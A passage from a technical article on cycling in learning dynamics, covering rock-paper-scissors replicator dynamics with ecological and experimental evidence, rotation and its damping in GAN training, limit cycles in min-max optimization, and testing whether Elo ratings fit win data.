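The rule fails only the stricter recurrence condition. If it stops at every equilibrium on the loop, a small nudge can push play off the loop. Play then moves to the chosen equilibrium, and further nudges can carry it back along the loop. The states in between therefore count as recurrent even though they are not equilibria. The straight-line rule meets even the stricter condition in nondegenerate games, which include almost all games and have only isolated equilibria.

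To use the straight-line rule, someone must already know an equilibrium. Researchers think a fast way to find equilibria is very unlikely to exist, and Biggar and colleagues prove that a fast procedure for computing the rule's direction would provide one. They conjecture that the same is true of every rule that always reaches equilibrium. They also prove that if both such a rule and a Lyapunov function for it were fast to compute, finding an equilibrium would reduce to following a computable function step by step until it stopped improving. The complexity classes PPAD and CLS would then be equal, which experts believe is false. So a function that guides play to equilibrium may exist in every game and still be impractical to compute.

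### Treating the cycle as the outcome

Some researchers conclude that the equilibrium concept is at fault. In *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018) propose defining a game's outcome as the set of states that are recurrent, in Conley's sense, under a specified learning rule. By Conley's theorem, every game then has something like a potential outside its recurrent states. *α-Rank*, a method for ranking AI agents, applies a similar idea by measuring how much time an evolutionary process spends on each strategy in the long run.

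Shapley's game is the best support for this view. Its equilibrium is unstable, while the cycle attracts nearby play and gives the players a higher total payoff than the equilibrium does. Biggar and Papadimitriou note that in a family of games based on Jordan's, the payoff on the cycle can exceed the equilibrium payoff by an arbitrarily large amount. They also describe proposals to predict play by the average position on Shapley's cycle, which some experimental economists have found more accurate than the Nash equilibrium.

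The proposal is much less informative in matching pennies. Under replicator dynamics, every state inside the square lies on a closed loop, so every pair of mixed strategies is recurrent and the predicted outcome is the entire square. The Nash equilibrium, by contrast, gives the correct long-run average. The predicted outcome also changes with the algorithm, since extrapolated learners with a small step size end up at the centre. Determining the recurrent set therefore requires knowing the learning rule as well as the payoffs.

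## Working out which way a rock-paper-scissors cycle spirals

In matching pennies, changes to the learning rule made play circle, spiral outward or converge. A population playing rock-paper-scissors can do all three under one rule, replicator dynamics, depending only on the payoffs. Let a win be worth w, a loss −l and a tie 0, and let r, p and s be the shares of the population playing rock, paper and scissors. The average payoff is then ws − lp for rock, wr − ls for paper and wp − lr for scissors.

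### Eigenvalues at the centre

When each strategy has a third of the population, all three earn the same, so this mix is a rest point. Let a and b be small amounts by which the shares of rock and paper exceed one third. The share of scissors then differs from one third by −a − b. To first order the mean payoff stays the same, so each share changes at one third of the change in its own payoff:

a' = −(wa + (w + l)b)/3, b' = ((w + l)a + lb)/3.

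The diagonal entries of the Jacobian add up to (l − w)/3, and its determinant is (w² + wl + l²)/9. The eigenvalues are therefore

(l − w)/6 ± i√3(w + l)/6.

| Stakes | Eigenvalues | Time per turn | Distance from the centre after one turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 2, l = 1 | −0.167 ± 0.866i | 7.3 | 0.30 times as large |
| w = l = 1 | ±0.577i | 10.9 | unchanged |
| w = 1, l = 2 | 0.167 ± 0.866i | 7.3 | 3.4 times as large |

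The population always turns in the same direction, from mostly rock to mostly paper to mostly scissors. The sign of l − w determines whether it also moves inward or outward.

### The product of the shares

The eigenvalues describe only the motion near the centre, but the product rps covers the whole triangle of possible mixes. Its logarithm changes at the sum of the three growth rates, which is the sum of the three payoffs minus three times the mean payoff. The payoffs sum to w − l, and the mean payoff is (w − l)(rp + ps + sr). If D is the distance from the centre, rp + ps + sr equals 1/3 − D²/2, so

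(ln rps)' = (3/2)(w − l)D².

If a win adds more to payoff than a loss subtracts, the product rps rises whenever all three strategies are present, except at equal shares, where it has its maximum of 1/27. Every population that starts with all three strategies therefore converges to equal shares, and −ln rps is a strict Lyapunov function. Up to constants, this function is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Harper uses for evolutionarily stable states.

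The population still rotates as it approaches the centre. Near the centre, with w = 2 and l = 1, its velocity points 79 degrees away from the direct route inward. A metric that made this the steepest direction would need a condition number of about 110. No continuous metric works at the centre, because the Jacobian's eigenvalues there are not real.

If w = l, the product stays constant and each path is a closed loop. If l is larger than w, the product falls toward zero and the path approaches the edges of the triangle. The population becomes almost all rock, then almost all paper, then almost all scissors, and stays in each state longer than in the one before. Robert May and Warren Leonard described this kind of cycle in 1975, in a model of three competing species.

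Each stay near a pure state lasts l/w times as long as the one before. When the population is almost all rock, paper grows like e^(wt) and scissors shrinks like e^(−lt). With w = 1 and l = 2, paper at a share of 1% takes about 4.6 units of time to take over, while scissors falls to about 0.01%. Scissors then takes about 9.2 units to displace paper, twice as long, and the smallest share is roughly squared each time.

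Cohen and Grossberg used May and Leonard's equations as their counterexample, a nearly symmetric system that oscillates. In these equations, an invading species grows at the rate 1 − α and a retreating one shrinks at the rate β − 1. For α = 0.99 and β = 1.02, these rates are 0.01 and 0.02, so the stays double in length in this system too, but a hundred times more slowly.

### Is the population maximizing its mean payoff?

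The mean payoff is (w − l)(1/3 − D²/2), which behaves differently in the three cases.

- With w = 2 and l = 1, it is highest at the centre, where the population ends up. But it does not always rise on the way. At 20% rock, 75% paper and 5% scissors, the mean payoff is about 0.20 and falling at 0.055 per unit of time, while the product of the shares is rising.
- With w = l = 1, it is zero at every mix, so there is nothing to maximize.
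- With w = 1 and l = 2, it is lowest at the centre, at −1/3, and highest in the pure states, where everyone ties and earns zero. It dips to about −1/4 during each takeover. Because the stays lengthen, its average over time approaches the maximum, but the population keeps leaving the states that achieve it.

Even in the first case, the population settles where the mean payoff is highest only because of the particular payoffs. Suppose everyone who meets a rock player receives an extra 1. This bonus belongs to the non-strategic part of the game, so it doesn't change any path. The population still spirals in to equal shares, where the mean payoff is now 2/3, although a population of only rock players would earn 1. The inward spiral's objective is therefore the product of the shares, not the population's mean payoff.

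### Mutation and noise

Mutation pulls the strategies' shares toward equality. If each strategy turns into each of the others at rate μ, displacements from the centre shrink at an additional rate of 3μ, and the real part of the eigenvalues becomes (l − w)/6 − 3μ. The outward spiral turns inward near the centre once μ exceeds (l − w)/18, or about 0.056 for w = 1 and l = 2. *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations* (2009) shows that below this rate the population settles into a stable limit cycle. In the zero-sum game, any positive μ turns the closed loops into inward spirals.

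In *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations*, Toupo and Strogatz (2015) found limit cycles for many other patterns of mutation, including a single route from one strategy to another. When equal shares remain an equilibrium, the threshold mutation rate is (l − w)/3 divided by the number of routes. They write in the abstract that arbitrarily small mutation rates can destabilize coexistence, but in their equations coexistence is already unstable without mutation whenever l exceeds w. Mutation keeps the outward spiral from reaching the edge.

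Noise pushes the population outward on average. Suppose random births and deaths in a population of N individuals add a variance of x(1 − x)/N per unit of time to a strategy with share x. A chance rise in one share lowers the others, so noise reduces the product rps on average, at a relative rate of 3/N. When w > l, selection raises the product at a relative rate of (3/2)(w − l)D². The two effects balance at D² = 2/(N(w − l)), which gives a distance of 0.1 for w = 2, l = 1 and N = 200. A finite population in the inward case therefore keeps circling at about this distance instead of coming to rest.

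The two effects on the product, averaged over all possible mixes, cancel when N = 21/(w − l). *Cyclic dominance and biodiversity in well-mixed populations* (2008) gives the same formula for one model of births and deaths, except that w − l is multiplied by a selection strength. For another model, it gives a threshold about twice as large. If a win scores 1, a defeat scores −0.8 and the selection strength is 0.45, the first model's threshold is about 233 individuals.

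Chance eventually eliminates a strategy at any population size. In the zero-sum case, noise moves the population from one closed loop to another until two of the three strategies die out, as Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2006) showed in *Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model*. Huang, Chen and Lin (2022) measured the average time to extinction over 10,000 simulated runs per setting in *Universal scaling of extinction time in stochastic evolutionary dynamics*. This time grows exponentially with the population size N if w > l, linearly if w = l, and logarithmically if w < l.

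The critical population size is the size at which the average drift of the product changes direction. Extinction can follow on either side of it, so the existence of a critical size is compatible with certain extinction, although the two have been presented as conflicting claims.

### Space and three strains of bacteria

In 2002, biologists tested the effect of space with three strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. One strain produces a toxin, one is sensitive to it and one is resistant. The toxin producer kills the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrows the toxin producer because making the toxin slows the producer's growth.

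The biologists grew all three strains together in shaken flasks and on plates, moving a sample to fresh medium every 24 hours. They transferred the bacteria between plates by pressing them onto velvet, which preserved the pattern of patches. On these plates, all three strains remained abundant for the full week, about 66 generations, and photographs showed patches of one strain advancing into patches of another. In the flasks, the sensitive strain and the toxin producer fell below detectable levels. The same happened on plates where the biologists mixed the patches by pressing the bacteria onto the velvet several times at different angles. This control shows that mixing caused the loss, rather than the change from a solid surface to liquid. Each treatment had three replicates.

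The flask result is consistent with an outward spiral in a finite population but doesn't demonstrate one, because the community lost two strains before completing one cycle. The experiment was also too short to show that coexistence on the plates would last. The biologists stopped after a week because new resistant mutants were arising from the sensitive strain.

*Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games* (Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey, 2007) simulates a version of May and Leonard's model on a grid, where individuals compete with their neighbours and move around. Without space, this model spirals outward. On the grid, all three species persisted in rotating spiral waves if a typical individual explored less than about 0.00045 of the area per generation. Above that mobility, the waves outgrew the grid and one species took over. For bacteria on a 10 cm dish,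 the threshold is about 500 square micrometres per second, which *E. coli* can exceed in very soft agar, so an experiment could test the prediction.

Huang and colleagues found that strategies on a grid continued to coexist even when a win scored 0 and a defeat scored −1. Different parts of the grid are at different stages of the cycle, so the local takeovers partly cancel in the totals. An observer who recorded only each strategy's total share could conclude that the population had converged, even though the strategy in every patch kept changing.

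### Side-blotched lizards

Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males hold large territories and dominate blue males. Blue males successfully guard their mates against yellow males, which sneak into the large orange territories to mate. Sinervo and Lively, in *The rock–paper–scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies* (1996), fitted a model of evolutionarily stable strategies to field data on the three types. According to *Multi-strategy evolutionary games*, they tracked the frequency of each type from 1990 to 1995 and estimated a payoff matrix that predicted oscillations.

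*Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* (Friedman, Magnani and colleagues, 2017) later tested the cycle by disturbing it. Researchers had stocked three sites near the original population, each with a different mix of colours. Friedman and colleagues used 14 years of data from these sites and 25 years from the original population. They estimated the payoffs by fitting replicator dynamics to the yearly changes, and confirmed that each colour does best against the next in the cycle.

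They also found that each colour does worst against itself, so even a defeat is better than a tie, and l is negative in the notation used here. A negative l strengthens the inward pull and slows the rotation. The fitted model spirals strongly inward with oscillations of 4 to 5 years, so disturbances such as weather and sampling noise must keep the observed cycles going. Climate brought the cycles at the four sites into step within ten generations.

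Both studies assumed that the colours come from three versions of one gene. *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game* (Corl, Guzman and colleagues, 2026) compared the genomes of 44 orange and 45 blue males and found a single region that separates them. All the orange males had two copies of one variant, and 42 of the blue males had at least one copy of another. Most yellow males also had the blue variant, and no third variant set them apart. Corl and colleagues conclude that males with the blue variant probably become yellow if they fail to get a territory. In 14 years of surveys, blue and yellow males also became common in the same years, which would not be expected if the colours came from three independent variants.

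This finding weakens the 2017 payoff estimates, which treat the three colours as separately inherited. If a fixed proportion of males with the blue variant turn yellow, the frequency of the orange variant is nearly enough to describe the population's state. A single number that changes continuously under a fixed rule cannot cycle, so the cycles would probably have to come from overshooting between generations rather than from rotation among the shares of the three colours.

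One version of the new model cycles every six generations, close to the five years seen in nature, whereas the three-variant model takes 44 generations. The variants also coexist more reliably in the new model. In simulations of 100 lizards over 1,000 generations, the three-variant model lost a variant in 91% of trials, while the new model lost one in 3% of trials when 40% of males with the blue variant became yellow.

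### Human players

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, ran 11 sessions with groups of eight people. Players chose mixtures of three strategies and earned payoffs against the group's average, while a coloured map showed which mixtures currently had the highest payoffs. Relative to a tie, a win in the "stable" game raised a player's payoff five times as much as the corresponding defeat lowered it. In the "unstable" games, this ratio was reversed. All the games had the same equilibrium, at shares of 25%, 25% and 50%.

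To measure cycling, Cason and colleagues drew a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle and counted how often the group's average crossed it in each direction. They then calculated an index by dividing the difference between the two counts by their sum, so it equals 1 or −1 when all crossings are in the same direction. In the stable game, when players could change strategy instantly, groups averaged 24.1 counterclockwise and 5.8 clockwise crossings per three-minute period. Reversing which strategy beat which reversed the rotation, which is good evidence that the payoffs caused it.

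Cycles were larger in the unstable games, as theory predicts. But in the stable game they shrank without disappearing, and groups were still about 0.1 from equilibrium in later periods. Cason and colleagues suggest that players may have adjusted in steps too large for the cycles to disappear. Random choices in a group of only eight could also keep the cycles going.

The payoffs again show that an equilibrium need not be the mix with the highest payoff. The equilibrium of the stable game yields 48, while equal shares of the three strategies would yield 49.33. Groups earned 47.6 to 48.0 in the stable game and 48.8 to 50.7 in the unstable ones, where ties have high payoffs, so a group earns more when its members bunch on one strategy.

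When players instead moved simultaneously in rounds, Cason and colleagues found no significant cycles in the stable game. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) reports significant cycles in that game too, after correcting what it describes as two mathematical mistakes in the counting method and placing the line throughout the triangle.

A larger experiment also supports cycling in rounds. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) had 360 students play 300 rounds in groups of six, paired at random each round. A tie paid 1, a defeat 0 and a win between 1.1 and 100, depending on the group. For each round, they measured the angle by which the group's mix of actions turned around the centre, then added up the angles. They excluded one group whose players rarely changed action. The others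 averaged between 0.018 and 0.031 turns per round, or one turn every 32 to 56 rounds, and cycling was no weaker in the second half.

These groups did not follow replicator dynamics. In the notation used here, l is 1 and w is the winning payoff minus 1, so the predicted rate of turning near the centre is proportional to the winning payoff. The rate should have been about 90 times as high with a winning payoff of 100 as with one of 1.1, but the measured rate did not significantly depend on the payoff.

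Wang and colleagues found a better explanation in how players responded to their last result. Winners tended to repeat their action, while losers often switched. A model using the measured response probabilities predicted between 0.017 and 0.035 turns per round, close to the observed rates, though those probabilities were measured in the same games. According to *The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game* (2019), the population can cycle in this model even if every player is equally likely to switch in either direction, as long as the chance of repeating an action depends on the last result.

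## Finding and damping rotation in adversarial training

In matching pennies, each player adjusts a single number. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the players are two neural networks, often with millions of weights, and their training can rotate for the same reason. The generator G turns random noise z into samples, such as images. The discriminator D gives each sample a score, and learns to score generated samples high and real ones low. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, write the quantity they fight over as

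L = E[f(D(G(z)))] + E[f(−D(x))],

where x is a real sample, E is an average and f is an increasing function. The discriminator adjusts its weights to raise L, and the generator adjusts its own to lower it. At the intended equilibrium, the generator reproduces the distribution of the real data and the discriminator scores all of it zero.

### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder and colleagues reduce this game to one weight per network. The real data are always the number 0, the generator always produces the number θ, and the discriminator gives a sample x the score ψx. Up to a constant, L is then f(ψθ), and training in continuous time follows

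θ' = −ψf'(ψθ), ψ' = θf'(ψθ).

The sum θ² + ψ² changes at the rate −2θψf' + 2θψf' = 0, so every path is a circle around the equilibrium θ = ψ = 0. The generator reaches the correct value, θ = 0, twice per turn, but the discriminator's slope ψ is largest in magnitude at those moments and pushes the generator past it.

The Jacobian at the equilibrium has eigenvalues ±f'(0)i. For the original GAN loss, f(t) = −ln(1 + e^(−t)), f'(0) is ½, so one trip around a small circle takes about 12.6 units of time. For f(t) = t, f' is 1 everywhere, so the field is the pure rotation x' = −y, y' = x. The calculations below use f(t) = t unless otherwise noted.

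When both players step simultaneously, they spiral outward, as in matching pennies. Each step of size h multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + h²). At h = 0.1, the distance grows 1.64-fold in 100 steps, which is about 1.6 turns around the equilibrium.

In practice, the networks usually take turns. If the generator updates first and the discriminator's update uses the new θ, the quantity θ² + ψ² − hθψ stays constant. For any h below 2, the weights therefore stay on an ellipse, so training no longer diverges but still doesn't converge. At h = 0.1, the ellipse's long axis is only 5% longer than its short one.

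Many GANs use a "non-saturating" loss, in which the generator maximizes f(−D(G(z))) instead of minimizing f(D(G(z))). Mescheder and colleagues find that this makes the Dirac-GAN converge in continuous time, but extremely slowly. With the original f, the squared distance from the centre shrinks at a rate of about θ²ψ², which is tiny when θ and ψ are small. Going from a distance of 0.1 to 0.05 takes about 2,400 units of time, or 190 turns around the centre.

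The toy example depends on its data being concentrated at a point. Nagarajan and Kolter had earlier proved that training converges locally, under some further assumptions, if the data and the generator's samples are spread over the whole space. Natural images probably lie close to a lower-dimensional surface. In that case, the loss does not discourage the discriminator from sloping in directions off the surface, and these slopes can keep pushing a generator that is already correct.

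### Measuring rotation in real GANs

A rotating system that converges in continuous time can still diverge when trained in discrete steps. If the eigenvalues at an equilibrium are −a ± bi, simultaneous gradient steps of size h converge only when h is below 2a/(a² + b²). *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with eigenvalues −1 ± 10i, for which the limit is about 0.02, compared with 2 without the rotation. In the paper's runs, a step size of 0.01 converged very slowly and 0.032 diverged.

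To test whether real GANs rotate, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, drew a straight line through weight space from the random starting weights to the best weights found in training. At points along the line and slightly beyond its end, they measured the cosine of the angle between the line and the joint gradient of both networks. Near an equilibrium that only attracts, the cosine changes sign as the line passes the equilibrium, while near one with pure rotation, the cosine stays close to zero except for a bump at the equilibrium.

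They trained GANs with two different losses on a mixture of two bell curves, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Every GAN showed the bump, usually with a sign switch. The Jacobians also had eigenvalues with large imaginary parts, so rotation occurs beyond toy examples. But it is only part of the motion. *Complex Momentum for Optimization in Games* (2021) computed all the eigenvalues for a small GAN with 723 weights and found that many were nearly real and some were nearly imaginary.

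Berard and colleagues also found that most end points of training were stable rest points of the joint motion. But the generator was always at a saddle point of its own loss, where it could still reduce that loss by moving in some direction with the discriminator frozen. These GANs had therefore not reached even a local Nash equilibrium, although they produced good samples.

A two-weight game shows how such a point can be stable. Let L = −½θ² + 2θψ − ψ², so that

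θ' = θ − 2ψ, ψ' = 2θ − 2ψ.

With ψ frozen at 0, zero maximizes the generator's loss, so its weight moves away exponentially. When both weights learn, the eigenvalues are −0.5 ± 1.32i and both weights return to zero, because the discriminator reacts before the generator gets far. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball that stays on a saddle because the saddle is spinning. Rotation can therefore stabilize training as well as make it difficult, and the point where training settles need not minimize either network's loss.

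### Telling cycling from collapse and instability

A GAN suffers from mode collapse when its generator covers only part of the data, such as a few of the ten digits. This can happen without rotation. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) explain that the usual loss rewards the generator for moving all its samples just past a single boundary between real and fake. They cite a proof that the loss has exponentially many bad local minima of this kind, where training can stop.

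When a GAN cycles, the part of the data that its generator covers keeps changing. Balduzzi and colleagues trained a GAN on 16 clusters of points arranged in a four-by-four grid. With simultaneous gradient steps, the generator first collapsed onto some of the clusters and later moved between them. Samples from one stage of training would show the same poor coverage whether the generator was staying on the same clusters or moving between them, so an observer needs samples from several stages.

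The length of the joint gradient also helps distinguish a collapsed resting state, where it is close to zero, from a cycle, where it is not. The gradient has to include both networks, because one can be nearly still while the other is moving.

Ordinary instability comes from steps that are too long. It can occur even when a single network minimizes a single loss, and it stops when the step size is reduced enough. A cycle of the continuous-time motion continues at smaller step sizes, but each turn takes proportionally more steps. Strong rotation around an equilibrium can be mistaken for ordinary instability in this test, because a small enough step may also make training converge, as in the example with eigenvalues −1 ± 10i.

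### Damping the rotation

A gradient penalty discourages the discriminator from having steep slopes. The version called R1 subtracts (γ/2)E|∇D(x)|², averaged over real data, from what the discriminator maximizes. R2 does the same over generated data. In the Dirac-GAN the slope is ψ everywhere, so either penalty gives ψ' = θ − γψ and the eigenvalues become

−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − 1).

Any positive γ makes the equilibrium attracting. At γ = 2 both eigenvalues are −1, and Mescheder and colleagues describe the field as locally free of rotation. It still isn't an ordinary gradient, because the off-diagonal entries of its Jacobian are −1 and 1, and a gradient would have equal ones. For γ above 2, the eigenvalues are real and distinct, so the motion is a gradient flow under a different metric. But increasing the penalty further slows learning, and at γ = 10 the eigenvalue closer to zero is only about −0.1.

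Mescheder and colleagues prove that GANs in general converge with R1 or R2 if training starts close to an equilibrium and the generator can reproduce the data exactly, among other conditions. They used R1 to train a generator of 1024 × 1024-pixel faces, while training without a penalty quickly collapsed on their image datasets. The widely used WGAN-GP penalty pulls the discriminator's slope toward 1 instead of 0. The discriminator therefore keeps moving the generator even at the equilibrium, and the Dirac-GAN does not converge.

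The other remedies keep the losses the same and change how the networks are updated. Let w stand for the weights of both networks and v(w) for their joint gradient update. The extragradient method, the extrapolation that made matching pennies spiral inward, first computes w⁺ = w + hv(w) and then moves w to w + hv(w⁺). On the Dirac-GAN, each step multiplies the state by 1 − h² ± ih. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) applies the method to GANs and traces it to Korpelevich (1976), who credited a 1963 idea of Polyak's.

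The optimistic variant of this method is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + 2hvₜ − hvₜ₋₁.

Peng, Dai and colleagues (2019) explain this update geometrically in *Training GANs with Centripetal Acceleration*. The update adds h(vₜ − vₜ₋₁) to a plain step, and for motion around a circle, the change in velocity points toward the centre. On the Dirac-GAN, plain steps drift outward at a relative rate of about h/2 per unit of time and the correction pulls inward at about h, so the net rate is about h/2 inward. Because this rate shrinks with the step size, Peng and colleagues gave the correction its own coefficient. In one experiment, they set that coefficient to 0.5 and the step size to 0.0005.

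Momentum adds β(wₜ − wₜ₋₁) to each plain step. If both networks use the same β and update simultaneously, each step multiplies the components of the Dirac-GAN's state by the roots of (x − 1)²(x − β)² + h²x² = 0. *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* shows that no real β makes the training converge in this case. If the networks take turns updating, the last term becomes h²x³, and suitable negative values of β bring every root inside the unit circle. The paper proves convergence with β = −½ for the generator and no momentum for the discriminator.

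Complex momentum also works with simultaneous steps. It keeps a running total m, replaces it with βm + v at each step, and moves the weights by h times the real part of m. A complex β makes the method add past gradients for a while, then subtract them, then add them again. With the original loss, β = 0.9e^(iπ/8) and h = 0.1, the distance from equilibrium shrinks to about a quarter in 100 steps. Doubling h makes the equilibrium unstable again. On BigGAN, a large image generator, *Complex Momentum for Optimization in Games* reports a small improvement in the best inception score (a measure of image quality) over ten runs, from 9.10 to 9.25.

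Symplectic gradient adjustment, the method of Balduzzi and colleagues, replaces v with v + λAv, where A is the antisymmetric part of the Jacobian. On the Dirac-GAN, Av points at the centre and the eigenvalues become −λ ± i. With λ = 1, the dynamics are the earlier spiral x' = −x − y, y' = x − y. On the grid of 16 clusters, the adjusted GAN converged to the correct distribution.

Because Av is perpendicular to v, the adjusted field is zero only where v is zero, so the method neither adds nor removes rest points. But it can change which of them attract. If the original eigenvalues are ε ± i for a positive ε smaller than λ, the adjusted ones have negative real part ε − λ, and training settles at a point it should have left. To prevent this, Balduzzi and colleagues choose the sign of λ with a test for whether a nearby rest point is stable, but their analysis does not cover saddle points.

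| Method, with h = 0.1 | Multipliers per step | Size after 100 steps (start = 1) | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | 1 ± 0.1i | 1.64 | – |
| Alternating steps | 0.995 ± 0.100i | about 1 | path |
| R1 or R2, γ = 2 | 0.9, twice | 0.0004 | the discriminator's objective |
| Extragradient | 0.99 ± 0.1i | 0.61 | path |
| Optimistic steps | 0.990 ± 0.1i | 0.61 | path |
| Alternating, generator momentum −½ | 0.996 ± 0.082i | 0.89 | path |
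| Symplectic adjustment, λ = 1 | 0.9 ± 0.1i | 0.00005 | path, sometimes stability |

For optimistic steps and momentum, the table lists only the pair of multipliers that dominates in the long run. The table does not rank the methods, since each has settings to tune and extragradient would do better with a longer step.

The penalty changes the game but preserves its intended equilibrium, because the discriminator is already flat there. Away from that equilibrium, the discriminator is no longer trained only to distinguish real from generated samples. The symplectic adjustment leaves the discriminator's original objective unchanged but, as Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge, can move a player in a direction that increases its own loss.

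### A simpler GAN

Huang and colleagues combined R1 and R2 with a "relativistic" loss, which judges each generated sample against a real one:

L = E[f(D(G(z)) − D(x))].

With the relativistic loss, the generator can no longer succeed by moving every sample past one common boundary, which addresses mode collapse. But the loss does not reduce rotation. In the Dirac-GAN, D(x) is zero for the real data, so L is again f(ψθ) and the parameters follow the same circles as before. Huang and colleagues prove that training with the relativistic loss alone does not always converge, and that adding R1 or R2 gives local convergence.

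They tested the combinations on images made of three handwritten digits, which form 1,000 equally common classes. With only R1, both the ordinary and the relativistic loss diverged early. With both penalties, training was stable, but the ordinary loss covered only 693 classes while the relativistic loss covered all 1,000. This is good evidence that non-convergence and collapse are separate problems that need different remedies. The early divergence also shows the limits of local theory, in which R1 alone is enough. Early in training, the generated images are far from the real ones, and a penalty on real images has little effect on the discriminator's slope elsewhere.

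The stable loss let Huang and colleagues remove many of the tricks in StyleGAN2, a leading GAN, and build a simpler model called R3GAN. They scored it by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better.

| Dataset | R3GAN | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, 256 × 256 pixels | 2.75 | StyleGAN2: 3.78 |
| Faces, 64 × 64 | 1.95 | EDM, a diffusion model: 2.39 |
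| CIFAR-10 | 1.96 | StyleGAN2 with data augmentation: 2.42 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 2.09 | EDM: 2.23 |

R3GAN needs one pass through its network to generate an image, whereas EDM needs 79 on the face and ImageNet tests. StyleGAN-XL has an even lower FID on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but its discriminator uses a classifier trained on ImageNet, which can make its FID misleadingly low.

Modernizing the networks contributed more to R3GAN's improvement than the new loss did directly. In shorter training runs on faces, the new loss reduced the FID of a stripped-down StyleGAN2 from 12.46 to 11.65, and the network changes then reduced it to 7.05. Huang and colleagues did not test R3GAN on large ImageNet images or on generating images from text.

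Diffusion models, which build an image through repeated denoising, had displaced GANs from most image generation well before 2026. Adversarial losses remain useful in larger systems, where they sharpen the output of autoencoders that compress images and sound, and help train fast generators to imitate slow diffusion models. More broadly, adversarial training includes training classifiers on inputs designed to fool them. Rotation can arise wherever two learners have opposed losses, although its strength depends on the rest of the objective.

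### Cycles that contain no solution

The remedies above are designed to work near an equilibrium. In *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020) show that training can instead converge to a cycle that contains no rest point. In their setting, x lowers a function Φ(x, y) and y raises it, using noisy gradients and steps that shrink toward zero. Simultaneous, alternating, extragradient and optimistic steps then all eventually follow the same continuous-time motion. Extragradient's inward pull is proportional to the step size, so it disappears as the steps shrink. If the shared motion has an attractor, such as one of these cycles, all of these algorithms converge to it with probability as close to 1 as desired, provided they start near it and take small enough steps.

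One of their examples adds a small term to the pure rotation, Φ = xy + ε(½y² − ¼y⁴), which gives

x' = −y, y' = x + ε(y − y³).

Half the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate ε(y² − y⁴). The average of this rate over a circle of radius r is ε(r²/2 − 3r⁴/8), which is positive when r² is below 4/3 and negative when it is above. Paths from inside and outside therefore approach a limit cycle with a radius of about 1.15. When ε is zero, extragradient converges to the origin, but for any small positive ε it ends up on the cycle if its step sizes shrink to zero. Success on a purely rotating game is thus weak evidence that a method will work on a slightly different game.

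Extragradient with a constant step can escape this cycle. Near the origin, the extra term pushes outward at a rate of about ε/2 and extragradient pulls inward at about h/2, so a step size h larger than about ε leads to the origin. But at the origin, y is at a minimum of the objective it should maximize. Since the origin is the only rest point, this game has no local Nash equilibrium.

In a second example, Φ = x(y − 0.45) + φ(x) − φ(y) with φ(z) = ¼z² − ½z⁴ + z⁶/6. Two limit cycles surround a stable rest point near (0.08, 0.41). The inner cycle repels nearby paths, so a path that starts outside it cannot reach the rest point and approaches the outer cycle instead. Hsieh and colleagues describe the rest point as desirable, but by their own definition it is not a local solution, because Φ curves upward in y there and y could raise Φ by moving in either direction. As in Berard and colleagues'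 GANs, the point is stable only because both sides keep adjusting.

Several second-order methods also failed on these examples, as did adaptive methods such as Adam, the usual choice for GANs. Averaging the weights over time hides the failure, because the average converges even though the gradient at that point is not zero. Hsieh and colleagues leave open whether such cycles occur in large GANs.

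## Testing whether wins or preferences fit on a single scale

No single number per strategy can explain who wins at rock-paper-scissors, because each strategy beats one and loses to the other. Chess ratings assume that this never happens among players. The Elo system gives each player a rating r, and the difference between two ratings determines the chance of winning:

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)).

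A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of games, and a lead of 400 points means winning 91%.

Let the margin Yᵢⱼ be 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds that i beats j. Elo's assumption is that Yᵢⱼ = rᵢ − rⱼ, so the table of margins is a gradient and the ratings are its potential. As with the gains in a potential game, the margins around every loop must sum to zero. If every pair has played, checking the loops of three players is enough. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, point out that exchange rates obey the same rule. The logarithms of the rates among seven currencies summed to zero around every triangle, up to rounding, so nobody could profit by trading around a loop.

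Fitting win rates to Elo ratings is a stricter condition than having no cycles. If A beats B in 75% of games and B beats C in 75%, Elo's formula requires A to beat C in 90%. If A beats C in only 75%, the order of the three players is still clear, but no Elo ratings fit all three results.

### Ratings and residuals for four players

HodgeRank, the method of Jiang and colleagues, fits ratings to a table of margins by least squares, just as the decomposition of games fits a potential to the players' gains. Suppose four players have these margins, in hundreds of Elo points:

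| | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| B | −3 | 0 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| C | −4 | −4 | 0 | 4 | −1 |
| D | −5 | 1 | −4 | 0 | −2 |

A beats everyone, while B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. The procedure has three steps.

1. Find the least-squares ratings. In a complete table with equal weights, each rating is simply the average of the player's row.
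2. Subtract the rating differences from the margins. Nothing remains for A's games. A margin of 3 remains for B over C, for C over D and for D over B.
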